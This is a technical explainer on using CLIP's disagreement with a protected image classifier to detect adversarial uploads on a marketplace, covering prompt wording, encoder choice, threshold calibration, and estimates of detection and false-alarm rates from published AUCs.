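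If the auxiliary model is almost certain of the true class, the full difference is about 2(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability for that class. The full difference therefore measures how unsure the classifier is about the true class, and an adversarially trained classifier is often unsure about clean images too. The confidence gap avoids most of this problem because it keeps the sign. It is −0.59 for the clean photograph, where the auxiliary model is more confident than the classifier, and 0.44 for the attacked one.

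Results on individual attacks differ from the averages. Against the adversarially trained classifier, the top-three difference reached only 45.71% on VNI-FGSM, worse than chance, while the disagreement score reached 94.90%. Against the ordinary classifier, the confidence gap was slightly better than the disagreement score on PGD with a budget of 8/255 (98.80% against 98.54%) but clearly worse on Triangle Attack (96.70% against 99.85%). Triangle Attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so it probably leaves the classifier with little confidence in the wrong label, which shrinks the gap.

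Han and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with CLIP or on ImageNet, but the ranking should carry over because their explanation concerns the classifier's confidence, not the auxiliary model's.

### Writing the descriptions

A class name on its own is often a poor description. Radford and colleagues give the example of "boxer", which means a dog breed in a dataset of pet photographs, but CLIP's text encoder could just as well encode it as an athlete. They also found that the text paired with an image in CLIP's training data is usually a sentence and rarely a single word. Putting the class name into the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points.

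Naming the general category in the prompt can also help. Radford and colleagues used "A photo of a {label}, a type of pet." for pets and variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}." for satellite images. The marketplace might use "A photo of a bat, a type of sports equipment."

The operator can also improve the detector by writing several descriptions per class, such as "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", and averaging their embeddings. Radford and colleagues averaged 80 descriptions per class on ImageNet and gained another 3.5 points over the single default description. Screening takes no longer, because the operator still stores one embedding per class.

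Better wording helps most on specialised tasks. *Meta-Prompting for Automating Zero-shot Visual Recognition with LLMs* (2024) uses MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model, to compare a single template with descriptions that language models wrote for each task. On ImageNet, the best of these descriptions raised accuracy only from 70.0% to 71.2%, and on CIFAR-10 they made no real difference. On a collection of textures, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 64.4%. On flower species, it rose from 71.7% to 80.6% with one language model's descriptions and to 75.9% with another's. Han and colleagues don't give the wording they used, but it probably matters little on their two data sets.

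Some label lists cause problems that better sentences can't solve:

- Two labels may mean nearly the same thing. If the vendor has both "handgun" and "pistol", CLIP may split its probability evenly between them, and every clean photograph of a pistol will score about 0.5. The operator can add the two probabilities together before subtracting from one. The detector will then miss an attack that turns one label into the other, but such an attack gains the seller nothing.
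- The vendor may have a catch-all label such as "other". No description fits it, so CLIP will nearly always give it a low probability. The operator can exclude images with this label from screening, but then a seller can evade the detector by aiming for "other".
- A label may be in another language or an internal code, and the operator has to translate it before CLIP can use it.

The operator can compare wordings without labelled images by checking which gives the highest agreement with the classifier on clean images. It is best to use different images from those that set the threshold, since otherwise the calibration images will appear to score better than new ones. Radford and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP during development on labelled validation sets, often with thousands of images, which they call unrealistic for true zero-shot use. The published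 accuracies may therefore be somewhat higher than an operator with a new task can expect.

### Preparing the images

ViT-L/14, the version of CLIP that Han and colleagues used, correctly classifies 96.2% of the small images in CIFAR-10. But Radford and colleagues suspect that CLIP is weaker than it could be on low-resolution images because its training included little variation in scale. On blurry house numbers from street photographs, CLIP read the full number correctly only 51% of the time.

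The resizing method also matters. While looking for duplicates in CLIP's training data, Radford and colleagues found that resizing an image with different algorithms could make the model's embeddings surprisingly dissimilar if the image contained fine textures such as fur or stripes. The operator should therefore use the same code to prepare the calibration images and the images to be screened.

CLIP's standard preparation scales the shorter side of a photograph to the required size and keeps only the middle square, which may crop out a knife near the edge of a wide photograph. If the vendor's classifier prepares images differently, the two models can disagree simply because they received different parts of the photograph. Padding the image to a square avoids this but makes the object smaller.

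### Choosing an encoder

Han and colleagues tested only the ViT-L/14 version of the original 2021 CLIP. Researchers have since trained more accurate models that work in much the same way. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces one family of these models, from Meta, and compares it with Google's SigLIP 2. The table shows zero-shot accuracy for models of similar size. The figures for the original CLIP come from Radford and colleagues.

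| Task | CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | SigLIP 2 L/16 (2025) | Perception Encoder L (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 384 × 384 | 336 × 336 |
| ImageNet | 75.3% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Breeds of pets | 93.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Models of cars | 77.3% | 95.8% | 93.7% |
| Species of flowers | 78.7% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Types of aircraft | 36.1% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Satellite images (RESISC45) | 71.6% | 75.5% | 75.7% |

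The image sizes differ, and the two teams may have worded their descriptions differently, so a gap of a point or two means little. The newer models are clearly better at telling apart cars, flowers and aircraft, but have improved much less on satellite images. More parameters don't help there. The largest Perception Encoder has about six times as many parameters in its image encoder and reaches 85.4% on ImageNet and 78.2% on aircraft, but only 75.8% on satellite images.

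Newer encoders are not always better classifiers. *TIPSv2* (2026) describes a family of encoders that do less well on ImageNet classification because the developers optimised them for a wide range of tasks. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) presents an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image. It classifies 49.32% of ImageNet images correctly without an instruction and 68.18% with the instruction "Classify the main object", which is still less than the original CLIP. A modified version of CLIP can also lose its ability to match images with texts. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that two such versions averaged 0.3% in retrieval tests, against 70.0% for the original ViT-B/16.

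Model size is also an unreliable guide. In *MIEB* (2025), a benchmark for image encoders, the much larger EVA-CLIP averages 64.1% on eleven broad zero-shot tasks, compared with 56.7% for the original ViT-L/14, but the original still does better on two of them. A larger text encoder is no reason to prefer a model either. Enlarging the Perception Encoder's text encoder showed no benefit, and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that a larger one can reduce performance.

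An operator who switches to SigLIP or SigLIP 2 has to decide how to turn similarities into probabilities. CLIP was trained with softmax to pick the right text from a whole batch. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP was trained on each image-text pair separately, with a sigmoid function. Each SigLIP probability therefore measures how likely one text is to fit the image, and the probabilities don't add up to 100% across the classes. The operator can still apply softmax to the similarities, using the scaling factor that came with the model, or can use the sigmoid probability of the classifier's label. The two methods give different scores, so the operator has to pick one before setting the threshold.

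Han and colleagues blame CLIP's weaker results on its lower accuracy on clean images, so a more accurate encoder should cause fewer false alarms. They didn't test whether the newer models resist attacks made against other classifiers as well as CLIP does. An operator who can make adversarial examples against a public classifier can check this before switching encoders.

### Tasks where CLIP is weak

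Specialised images are a bigger obstacle than the choice of encoder. The original ViT-L/14 detects tumours in images of lymph nodes with 58.8% accuracy, on a yes-or-no task where guessing would give about 50%. It correctly classifies 50.3% of German traffic signs and 59.9% of EuroSAT's satellite images of different types of land use. Accuracy can also vary widely within a domain. *SATIN* (2023), which combines many satellite data sets, reports 84% for ViT-L/14 on one of them and 11% on another.

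Radford and colleagues found that CLIP recognised 88% of handwritten digits, while a simple statistical model that used only the raw pixel values recognised 92.5%. They searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that looked like these digits. They conclude that CLIP does little to solve the problem of unfamiliar data and instead relies on training data that covers nearly everything.

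An operator with specialised images might look for a similar model trained on that domain, such as those researchers have trained for medical imaging. Another option is to train a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of a few labelled images. Across 20 data sets, Radford and colleagues found that written descriptions worked about as well on average as a linear classifier trained on four labelled images per class. On EuroSAT and the flower species, a classifier trained on just one labelled image per class did better than the descriptions.

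This option still doesn't need the vendor's training data, because the labelled images can come from where the classifier is used. The protected classifier can supply the labels by classifying clean images. An operator whose vendor returns only labels like "class 17" could build an auxiliary model this way without knowing what class 17 is. Han and colleagues didn't test this variant, and the auxiliary model may learn some of the classifier's mistakes.

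### Checking agreement before deployment

Before relying on the detector, the operator can test whether CLIP suits the task by running CLIP and the classifier on several hundred clean images. The images don't need true labels, because the test only measures how often the two models' most likely labels match.

The accuracies of the two models limit how often they can agree. If the classifier labels a fraction a of the images correctly and CLIP a fraction b, they agree on at most 1 − |a − b| of them. A tumour classifier with 90% accuracy and CLIP with 58.8% could agree on at most about 69% of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary VGG19 that Han and colleagues protected has 92.21% accuracy, so it could agree with CLIP on up to 96% of the test images. Their adversarially trained VGG19 has only 74.19% accuracy, so it must disagree with CLIP on at least 22%. Han and colleagues tested only images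 that the classifier had labelled correctly, which excludes most of these disagreements, but an operator can't exclude them.

The detector can catch more attacks when CLIP and the classifier rarely disagree on clean images. When they prefer different labels, CLIP gives the classifier's label a probability of at most 50%, so the disagreement score is at least 0.5. If they disagree on 22% of clean images and the operator accepts alarms on 5%, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of over three quarters of those disagreements, and an attack has to score even higher to raise an alarm. If they disagree on only 3% of clean images, the threshold can be much lower, and few attacks that leave CLIP unaffected will score below it.

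The operator should also check agreement for each class. The average could be 93% even if the models almost never agree on one class, perhaps because its description is wrong or the vendor uses the class name differently. If agreement is close to zero for every class, the list of descriptions is probably in the wrong order.

Nobody has published a minimum level of agreement, but the operator can test the detector by simulating attacks, without making any adversarial examples. The operator takes clean images, replaces the classifier's label with a wrong one and computes the disagreement score as before. The marketplace, for example, would take photographs of knives and pretend that the classifier had returned "spoon". The share of scores above the threshold estimates the detection rate for attacks that fool the classifier and don't affect CLIP. Real attacks often affect CLIP a little, so the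 estimate is optimistic, and a detector that fails this test will almost certainly fail against real attacks too.

### Setting the threshold

A fixed alarm threshold, such as a disagreement score of 0.5, can make a detector miss attacks even when its scores separate them from clean images. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) describes a detector that gave images from a weak attack higher scores than clean images, but the scores were still so small that a threshold of 0.5 labeled nearly all of the adversarial images clean. A threshold of 0.001 would have classified over 99% correctly.

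This is why the threshold should come from the calibration images. Even if exactly 5% of them score above it, the false alarm rate on new images will differ from 5%, because the threshold depends on which calibration images were used. The standard error of this rate is about √(0.05 × 0.95 / n), where n is the number of calibration images. The rate will be within two standard errors of the target about 95% of the time.

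| Calibration images | Number above the threshold | Standard error in percentage points | Likely range of the true false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1.5 | 2% to 8% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.3 | 4.4% to 5.6% |

The operator needs four times as many images to halve the error. Lower false alarm rates are harder to set accurately. At a target of 1%, the threshold depends on the two highest of 200 scores, and the standard error of 0.7 percentage points is nearly as large as the target. An operator who wants a rate this low should use several thousand images, which a busy marketplace can collect in a day.

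If the threshold equals the eleventh-highest of 200 calibration scores, so that ten are above it, the false alarm rate on new images is also slightly biased, averaging 11/201, or 5.5%, rather than 5%. Using the tenth-highest score gives 10/201, or just under 5%. This correction comes from conformal prediction, a set of methods for turning calibration scores into guarantees, which *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* applies to CLIP. It holds for any auxiliary model, provided that the new clean images come from the same source as the calibration images. With a bad auxiliary model, the detector keeps the intended false alarm rate but misses more attacks.

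If CLIP often disagrees with the classifier, the threshold may be 0.999 or higher, where rounding can make different scores look the same. The operator can then use −log g_y(x) as the score, which ranks the images in the same order but spreads out the highest scores.

The threshold is valid only for the setup that produced it, so the operator has to recompute it after changing the descriptions, the encoder or the image preparation, and after the vendor updates the classifier. A vendor may not announce an update, but a sudden change in the share of images that trigger an alarm is a good sign of one.

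### When the calibration images mislead

The table of standard errors assumes that the calibration images are a random sample of the clean images the detector will process. If they aren't, collecting more of them won't help. Suppose the marketplace calibrates on photographs from professional sellers, and 5% of those raise an alarm. Private sellers take darker and more cluttered photographs, and 15% of those raise an alarm. If each group uploads half of the photographs, the overall false alarm rate is 10%, twice the 5% target, and three quarters of the false alarms fall on private sellers.

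Near-duplicates cause a similar error. If 40 of the 200 calibration photographs come from one seller and show the same set of spoons, together they provide little more information than one image. A random sample across sellers, product categories and several weeks avoids most of these problems. The operator can also check the false alarm rate separately for each group, although 40 images give only a rough estimate.

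If the operator removes calibration images that the classifier got wrong and sets the threshold to flag 5% of the rest, the real false alarm rate will be higher than 5%. Removing these images lowers the threshold because their scores are high, but the classifier will make the same kinds of mistakes after deployment, and the detector will flag many of them. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) found that its own detector also flagged clean images that the classifier had mislabelled, and described this as common among detectors.

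Adversarial examples among the calibration images have the opposite effect and push the threshold higher than the operator intended. Suppose four of the 200 images are attacks and have the four highest scores. Ten images still lie above the threshold, but only six are clean, so the false alarm rate is about 3%. With 20 attacks, all at the top, the threshold falls in the middle of them. About half of all similar attacks will then pass, and no clean image in the sample raises an alarm. A seller who knows when the marketplace calibrates could upload such images on purpose.

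Inspecting the highest-scoring images is of limited help, because a moderator can see that a photograph labelled "spoon" shows a knife, but not whether an attack or an ordinary mistake caused the wrong label. The operator can more safely use photographs from before the marketplace introduced the classifier, when sellers had no reason to attack it, or take new ones. Old photographs may no longer resemble current uploads, so the operator can compare their scores with those of a recent sample. If the recent sample has many more scores close to 1, either the uploads have changed or some of them are attacks, and a moderator should examine the high-scoring photographs before adding them to the calibration set.

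## How accurate the detector is, and what that means in alarms

Han and colleagues report average AUCs between 94% and 98% for the detector with CLIP as the auxiliary model. They don't report what share of attacks the detector catches at a fixed false alarm rate, such as the 5% they suggest. An operator has to estimate that share from the AUC, and the estimate is lower than the AUC.

### The classifiers, images and attacks

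Han and colleagues protected four classifiers. For CIFAR-10, they trained one VGG19 with ordinary training and another with adversarial training. For ImageNet, they downloaded an ordinary ResNet50 and an adversarially trained one.

The attacks used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, they used all such images in the 10,000-image test set, about 9,221 for the ordinary VGG19 and 7,419 for the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, they used 1,000 images for each classifier, one from each class.

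Seven attacks, three of them in two versions, gave ten settings:

| Attack | Settings |
|---|---|
| PGD | Budget of 1/255 in two steps; budget of 8/255 in ten steps |
| AutoAttack | Budgets of 1/255 and 8/255 |
| Carlini-Wagner | Confidence margins of 0 and 1, with no fixed budget |
| DeepFool | No fixed budget |
| Square | Budget of 8/255, with 5,000 to 20,000 queries to the classifier |
| Triangle Attack | No fixed budget, with 500 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet |
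| VNI-FGSM | Budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on ImageNet |

VNI-FGSM used substitute models closely related to the protected classifiers: a VGG13 for the VGG19s and a ResNet152 for the ResNet50s. In all ten settings, the attacker ignores the auxiliary model.

The main comparison is between CLIP and the default auxiliary model, the vision transformer ViT-L/16. Unlike CLIP, ViT-L/16 had learned from the training images of both data sets.

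### CLIP's average scores

The table gives the average AUC over the ten settings for four auxiliary models and for the older detectors that Han and colleagues used as baselines. SID and EPS-AD appear twice because the researchers trained them once on attacks against a stand-in classifier and once on attacks against the protected classifier, which require its weights.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained |
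|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with CLIP | 98.36% | 98.37% | 95.34% | 94.28% |
| Disagreement with ViT-L/16 | 99.29% | 99.30% | 98.31% | 96.81% |
| Disagreement with an adversarially trained ResNet34 | 95.14% | 92.75% | – | – |
| Disagreement with an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-S | – | – | 96.93% | 95.06% |
| Feature squeezing | 82.36% | 63.80% | 76.14% | 67.34% |
| DiffPure, used as a detector | 94.59% | 71.26% | 92.83% | 67.43% |
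| SID, using a stand-in | 82.12% | 73.84% | – | – |
| SID, using the classifier's weights | 87.58% | 77.56% | – | – |
| EPS-AD, using a stand-in | – | – | 85.80% | 91.53% |
| EPS-AD, using the classifier's weights | – | – | 87.49% | 93.56% |

CLIP beats every baseline on average, including the versions that use the classifier's weights. Its lead over the best baseline that doesn't use those weights ranges from 2.5 points on the ordinary ResNet50 to 24.5 points on the adversarially trained VGG19. The lead of 4.70 to 25.46 points reported in the abstract is for the vision transformer.

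CLIP is less accurate than the vision transformer in every comparison. On the ordinary ResNet50, CLIP's AUC of 95.34% means that a clean image scores higher than an adversarial one in 4.66% of pairs, compared with 1.69% for the transformer. CLIP therefore misranks almost three times as many pairs, although the two AUCs differ by only about three percentage points.

The test conditions somewhat favored the baselines. Han and colleagues tuned each detector's parameters for its best performance, and trained SID on examples of the same attack it then had to detect. DiffPure's diffusion models had been pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it also had some help from training data that the marketplace lacks. Feature squeezing is the only baseline in the table that could have run without such data. CLIP beat it in 39 of the 40 combinations of classifier and attack setting, and lost by 0.06 points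 in the other, DeepFool against the ordinary ResNet50.

### Results for individual attacks

CLIP's lead over the other baselines is less consistent. On the ordinary ResNet50, it has a higher AUC than all three in only three of the ten settings: Carlini-Wagner with a margin of 0, Square Attack, and Triangle Attack.

| Attack on the ordinary ResNet50 | CLIP | ViT-L/16 | Feature squeezing | DiffPure | EPS-AD, using a stand-in |
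|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 95.15% | 98.45% | 91.50% | 96.38% | 96.64% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 95.91% | 98.54% | 24.48% | 97.59% | 99.89% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 95.83% | 98.74% | 90.07% | 97.70% | 96.90% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 96.95% | 98.90% | 32.08% | 97.97% | 99.77% |
| Carlini-Wagner, margin 0 | 93.94% | 98.17% | 92.46% | 91.53% | 92.07% |
| Carlini-Wagner, margin 1 | 94.47% | 98.20% | 84.79% | 95.42% | 99.84% |
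| DeepFool | 95.37% | 98.36% | 95.43% | 86.55% | 55.48% |
| Square | 94.61% | 97.80% | 87.64% | 85.22% | 62.43% |
| Triangle Attack | 95.86% | 97.80% | 88.17% | 83.62% | 55.55% |
| VNI-FGSM | 95.29% | 98.11% | 74.75% | 96.30% | 99.38% |

EPS-AD detects 99.89% on PGD with a budget of 8/255, against 95.91% for CLIP, but does little better than chance on DeepFool and Triangle Attack. It was trained on FGSM examples, so it may have learned to recognise the kind of noise that gradient steps with a fixed budget produce. Feature squeezing does much worse than chance on the strongest attacks because, according to Han and colleagues, squeezing changes the labels of strong adversarial examples less often than those of clean images.

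Across all four classifiers, CLIP beats every baseline that doesn't use the classifier's weights in 26 of the 40 combinations, including all ten on the adversarially trained VGG19, eight on the ordinary VGG19 and five on the adversarially trained ResNet50. Its lowest AUC is 90.98%, while every baseline falls below 60% in at least one setting. An operator who can't know which attack the sellers will use has good reason to prefer CLIP for this consistency, even if another detector is better against PGD.

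On CIFAR-10, CLIP does worst against VNI-FGSM, with 95.57% for the ordinary VGG19 and 93.43% for the adversarially trained one. This makes sense because the attack is designed to transfer. The vision transformer also does worst on this attack. But on the ordinary ResNet50, CLIP handles VNI-FGSM about as well as the other attacks, despite the larger budget.

CLIP's lowest AUC, 90.98%, comes from one of the weakest attacks, PGD with a budget of 1/255, against the adversarially trained ResNet50. With a budget of 8/255, the AUC rises to 96.13%. This is probably because such a small change can fool an adversarially trained classifier only when the image was already close to a second class, such as a similar breed of dog. CLIP may then give that second class a fair amount of probability too. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, most of them easy to tell apart, the budget makes almost no difference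 to CLIP's AUC for the adversarially trained VGG19.

### Why CLIP does worse than the vision transformer

Han and colleagues explain CLIP's weaker scores by its lower accuracy on clean images, and the CIFAR-10 results fit that explanation. The vision transformer labels 98.35% of the test images correctly, CLIP 96.2% (measured by Radford and colleagues), and the adversarially trained ResNet34 83.44%. Their AUCs follow the same order. But three models are not much evidence, and the ResNet34 is also handicapped by its architecture, which resembles that of the VGG19 it is checking.

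On the ordinary ResNet50, CLIP's AUC stays between 93.94% and 96.95%, whether the attack is a two-step PGD or a Square search with thousands of queries. This small variation also suggests that high scores on clean images are holding the AUC down, because they would lower it by a similar amount for every attack. If some attacks were fooling CLIP and others were not, the AUC would probably vary more.

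### From AUC to a detection rate

A detection rate at 5% false alarms can be worked out from the AUC by assuming a shape for the two sets of scores. The usual assumption is that the scores of clean images and adversarial examples, perhaps after stretching the scale, follow two normal distributions (bell curves) of equal spread. If d is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, then:

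- AUC = Φ(d/√2)
- detection rate at 5% false alarms = Φ(d − 1.645)

In a standard normal distribution, 5% of values lie above 1.645. For CLIP on the ordinary ResNet50, the AUC of 95.34% gives d/√2 = 1.68, so d = 2.37. Subtracting 1.645 leaves 0.73, and Φ(0.73) is about 77%.

The other rates in the table are estimates, calculated from the average AUCs in the same way. Han and colleagues did not measure them.

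| Auxiliary model | Protected classifier | AUC | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | VGG19, ordinary | 98.36% | 92% | 76% |
| CLIP | VGG19, adversarially trained | 98.37% | 92% | 76% |
| CLIP | ResNet50, ordinary | 95.34% | 77% | 52% |
| CLIP | ResNet50, adversarially trained | 94.28% | 72% | 46% |
| ViT-L/16 | VGG19, ordinary | 99.29% | 97% | 87% |
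| ViT-L/16 | VGG19, adversarially trained | 99.30% | 97% | 87% |
| ViT-L/16 | ResNet50, ordinary | 98.31% | 91% | 75% |
| ViT-L/16 | ResNet50, adversarially trained | 96.81% | 84% | 62% |

On the ordinary ResNet50, a three-point difference in AUC therefore corresponds to a 14-point difference in detection rate. The detector misses 23% of attacks with CLIP and 9% with the vision transformer.

The real detection rates may be quite different, because disagreement scores don't look much like bell curves. Most clean images score close to 0 and most attacks close to 1, with a minority of clean images scattered among the attacks. Suppose that 90% of clean images score lower than every attack, and the other 10% score just like attacks because CLIP gets them so wrong. On average, an attack then outscores all of the first group and half of the second, so the AUC is 90% + 5% = 95%, almost the same as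 CLIP's on the ordinary ResNet50. To keep false alarms at 5%, the operator has to set the threshold at the middle of the second group's scores. That is also the middle of the attacks' scores, so the detector catches only 50% of attacks, but it would catch all of them if the operator accepted 10% false alarms.

In principle, a detector with an AUC of 95.34% could catch anywhere from about 7% to 100% of adversarial images at a 5% false alarm rate. The detection rate depends on how the share of clean images that CLIP gets badly wrong compares with the false alarm rate the operator can accept. CLIP mislabels about a quarter of ImageNet images, though probably a smaller share of those that a ResNet50 gets right, so the pessimistic example is plausible.

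Other researchers do report these rates. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which describes a different kind of detector, gives the detection rate at 1% false alarms alongside the AUC because too many false alarms would make a security tool impractical. In *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured a detection rate of about 80% at 5% false alarms for their own detector on six commercial image services. That is close to the 77% estimated for CLIP, but the CLIP figure was calculated from benchmark results and theirs was measured on real services, so the two figures don't show which detector is better.

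### How many alarms are genuine

Suppose the marketplace receives 100,000 photographs a day and one in 1,000 is adversarial (an invented rate, since the true one is unknown). Then 100 photographs are adversarial and 99,900 are clean. With a detection rate of 77% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags 77 adversarial photographs and 4,995 clean ones. Only 77 of the 5,072 alarms, or 1.5%, are correct.

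A flagged photograph has about one chance in 66 of being an attack, compared with one in 1,000 for one picked at random. But a moderator who takes 30 seconds per photograph would need 42 hours to check one day's alarms. If the marketplace rejects flagged photographs automatically, as Han and colleagues assume, it turns away 65 honest uploads for every attack it stops.

A better auxiliary model hardly helps with this. At the vision transformer's estimated detection rate of 91%, 1.8% of alarms would be genuine, and even a detector that caught every attack would reach only 2.0% as long as it also flagged 5% of clean photographs. Reducing the false alarm rate does more, but it costs detections:

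| False alarm rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | Clean photographs flagged, of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77 | 4,995 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 52 | 999 | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 24 | 100 | 19% |

The last row relies heavily on the assumption of normal distributions, because it concerns the most extreme thousandth of clean images.

The share of uploads that are attacks matters just as much. At a false alarm rate of 5%, about 13% of alarms are genuine if one photograph in 100 is adversarial, but only 0.15% are if it is one in 10,000. If people rarely attack a service, almost all of its alarms will be false, even if the detector has a high AUC.

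The marketplace can cut false alarms by using what it knows about sellers' aims. A seller who wants to list a knife has to turn a forbidden label into an allowed one, so the marketplace can ignore an alarm unless CLIP itself labels the image as a weapon. If CLIP does so for one false alarm in 50 (another invented figure), about 100 false alarms a day would remain, along with at most 77 genuine ones, so up to 44% of the alarms would be genuine. The marketplace would lose some of the 77 because some attacks would also stop CLIP from recognising the weapon.

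### Images that the classifier already gets wrong

These calculations still assume that the classifier labels every clean photograph correctly, because Han and colleagues left out the images it got wrong. This is common practice and makes sense for measuring attacks, since nobody needs to attack an image that is already mislabeled. But a marketplace can't leave out misclassified images, and the detector tends to flag them. The adversarially trained VGG19 has an accuracy of 74.19%, so its tests left out more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images.

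The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the effect. With an accuracy of 96.2%, CLIP mislabels about 380 of the 10,000 test images, while the adversarially trained VGG19 mislabels 2,581. Even if all of CLIP's mistakes fall among those 2,581, CLIP labels at least 2,201 of them correctly. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of the images VGG19 labels correctly raise an alarm, and that the detector flags every image that VGG19 mislabels and CLIP labels correctly.

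| Clean images in the CIFAR-10 test set | Ordinary VGG19 | Adversarially trained VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correctly | 9,221 | 7,419 |
| Alarms among these, at 5% | 461 | 371 |
| Mislabelled | 779 | 2,581 |
| Alarms among these, at least | 399 | 2,201 |
| All alarms, at least | 860 | 2,572 |
| False alarm rate on all clean images, at least | 8.6% | 25.7% |

A detector with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% would therefore flag about a quarter of all clean images when used with the adversarially trained classifier. Han and colleagues say an advantage of their detector is that it works equally well with ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers, and the AUCs on correctly labelled images support this. But when the clean images that the classifier mislabels are included, the adversarially trained VGG19 would cause about three times as many false alarms as the ordinary one.

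The operator can bring the false-alarm rate back to 5% by calibrating on all clean images, but then the detector misses more attacks. At that rate, only 500 of the 10,000 clean images can raise an alarm. Even if all 500 are mislabelled, they make up 19% of the 2,581 clean images that the adversarially trained VGG19 mislabels. If mislabelled images score exactly like attacks, the detector would therefore catch at most 19% of attacks on that model and 64% on the ordinary VGG19. The AUCs on all clean images would then be about 86% and 95%, respectively, down from 98% for both.

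This is probably too pessimistic. Classifiers tend to mislabel images that are hard to recognise, and CLIP may be unsure about many of them too, which would give them lower scores than an attacked photograph of an obvious airplane. Scoring the images that Han and colleagues left out would settle this without any new attacks. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* looked at such images separately, and attributes the alarms on them to the design of its detector, which, like the disagreement score, uses the wrong label itself as evidence of an attack.

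At least 2,201 of the 2,572 alarms for the adversarially trained VGG19 would be for images with a wrong label. A marketplace could use these alarms to correct labels, but if it blocked the flagged sellers as attackers, it would be punishing them for the classifier's mistakes.

### Attacks that failed

Many attacks in the tests didn't change the classifier's label. Han and colleagues report how often each attack succeeded, and some of the rates for the adversarially trained classifiers are very low.

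| Attack | VGG19, ordinary | VGG19, adversarially trained | ResNet50, ordinary | ResNet50, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 38.21% | 4.92% | 95.20% | 10.50% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 100.00% | 45.37% | 100.00% | 75.50% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 46.31% | 6.36% | 100.00% | 13.30% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100.00% | 50.51% | 100.00% | 81.50% |
| Square | 99.87% | 44.68% | 100.00% | 62.00% |
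| VNI-FGSM | 89.35% | 3.48% | 97.70% | 9.24% |

DeepFool and Triangle Attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against all four classifiers. Unlike the other attacks, they have no fixed limit on the size of the change and can keep enlarging it until the label flips, so their success rates aren't comparable with the rest.

Han and colleagues don't say whether they counted failed attacks when they calculated the AUCs, but they very likely left out all or nearly all of them. When an attack fails, the classifier still returns the correct label, and CLIP will usually agree with it, so the image should score about the same as a clean one. VNI-FGSM succeeded on 3.48% of images against the adversarially trained VGG19. If the detector had ranked all of these above every clean image and the other 96.52% no better than chance, the AUC would have been about 52%, far below the reported 93.43%.

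The baselines also seem to have been scored only on successful attacks. DiffPure reached an AUC of 87.00% on Carlini-Wagner with a margin of 0 against the same classifier. This attack succeeded 62.37% of the time, so counting the failures would have limited the AUC to about 81%.

Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, since they do no harm, but it means that some of the AUCs are based on few images. If the success rates refer to the images attacked, a rate of 3.48% leaves about 258 of 7,419 images. For the adversarially trained ResNet50, about 92 images remain for VNI-FGSM and 105 for PGD with a budget of 1/255. By a standard approximation, the standard error of CLIP's AUC is about 2 percentage points in both of these settings, compared with half a point when all 1,000 attacks succeed. CLIP's low score of 90.98% could therefore be 87% or 95% on another sample. Han and colleagues report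 no margins of error, and the average AUC gives these settings the same weight as those with ten times as many images.

The AUC also doesn't account for attacks that fail to fool the classifier. The marketplace needs to know the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. The next table estimates this share for ImageNet by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its images that CLIP misses at 5% false alarms. The miss rate comes from CLIP's AUC for that attack, again assuming normal distributions.

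| Attack | Attempts that get past the ordinary ResNet50 and CLIP | Attempts that get past the adversarially trained ResNet50 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 23% | 4% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 21% | 15% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 16% | 16% |
| VNI-FGSM, 16/255 | 23% | 3% |

CLIP has a lower average AUC with the adversarially trained ResNet50, but fewer attacks get through in three of these four cases because so many fail to fool the classifier. The strongest attack in the table, AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, gets through equally often with either classifier. Adversarial training also makes the classifier misclassify more clean images, and these mistakes cause false alarms. The marketplace can ask the vendor whether its classifier was adversarially trained.

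### No replication so far

As of October 2026, no one appears to have replicated these results, released a later version of the work or tested CLIP's disagreement score on a third data set. All the AUCs come from one research group, which used two data sets, two classifier architectures and one version of CLIP.

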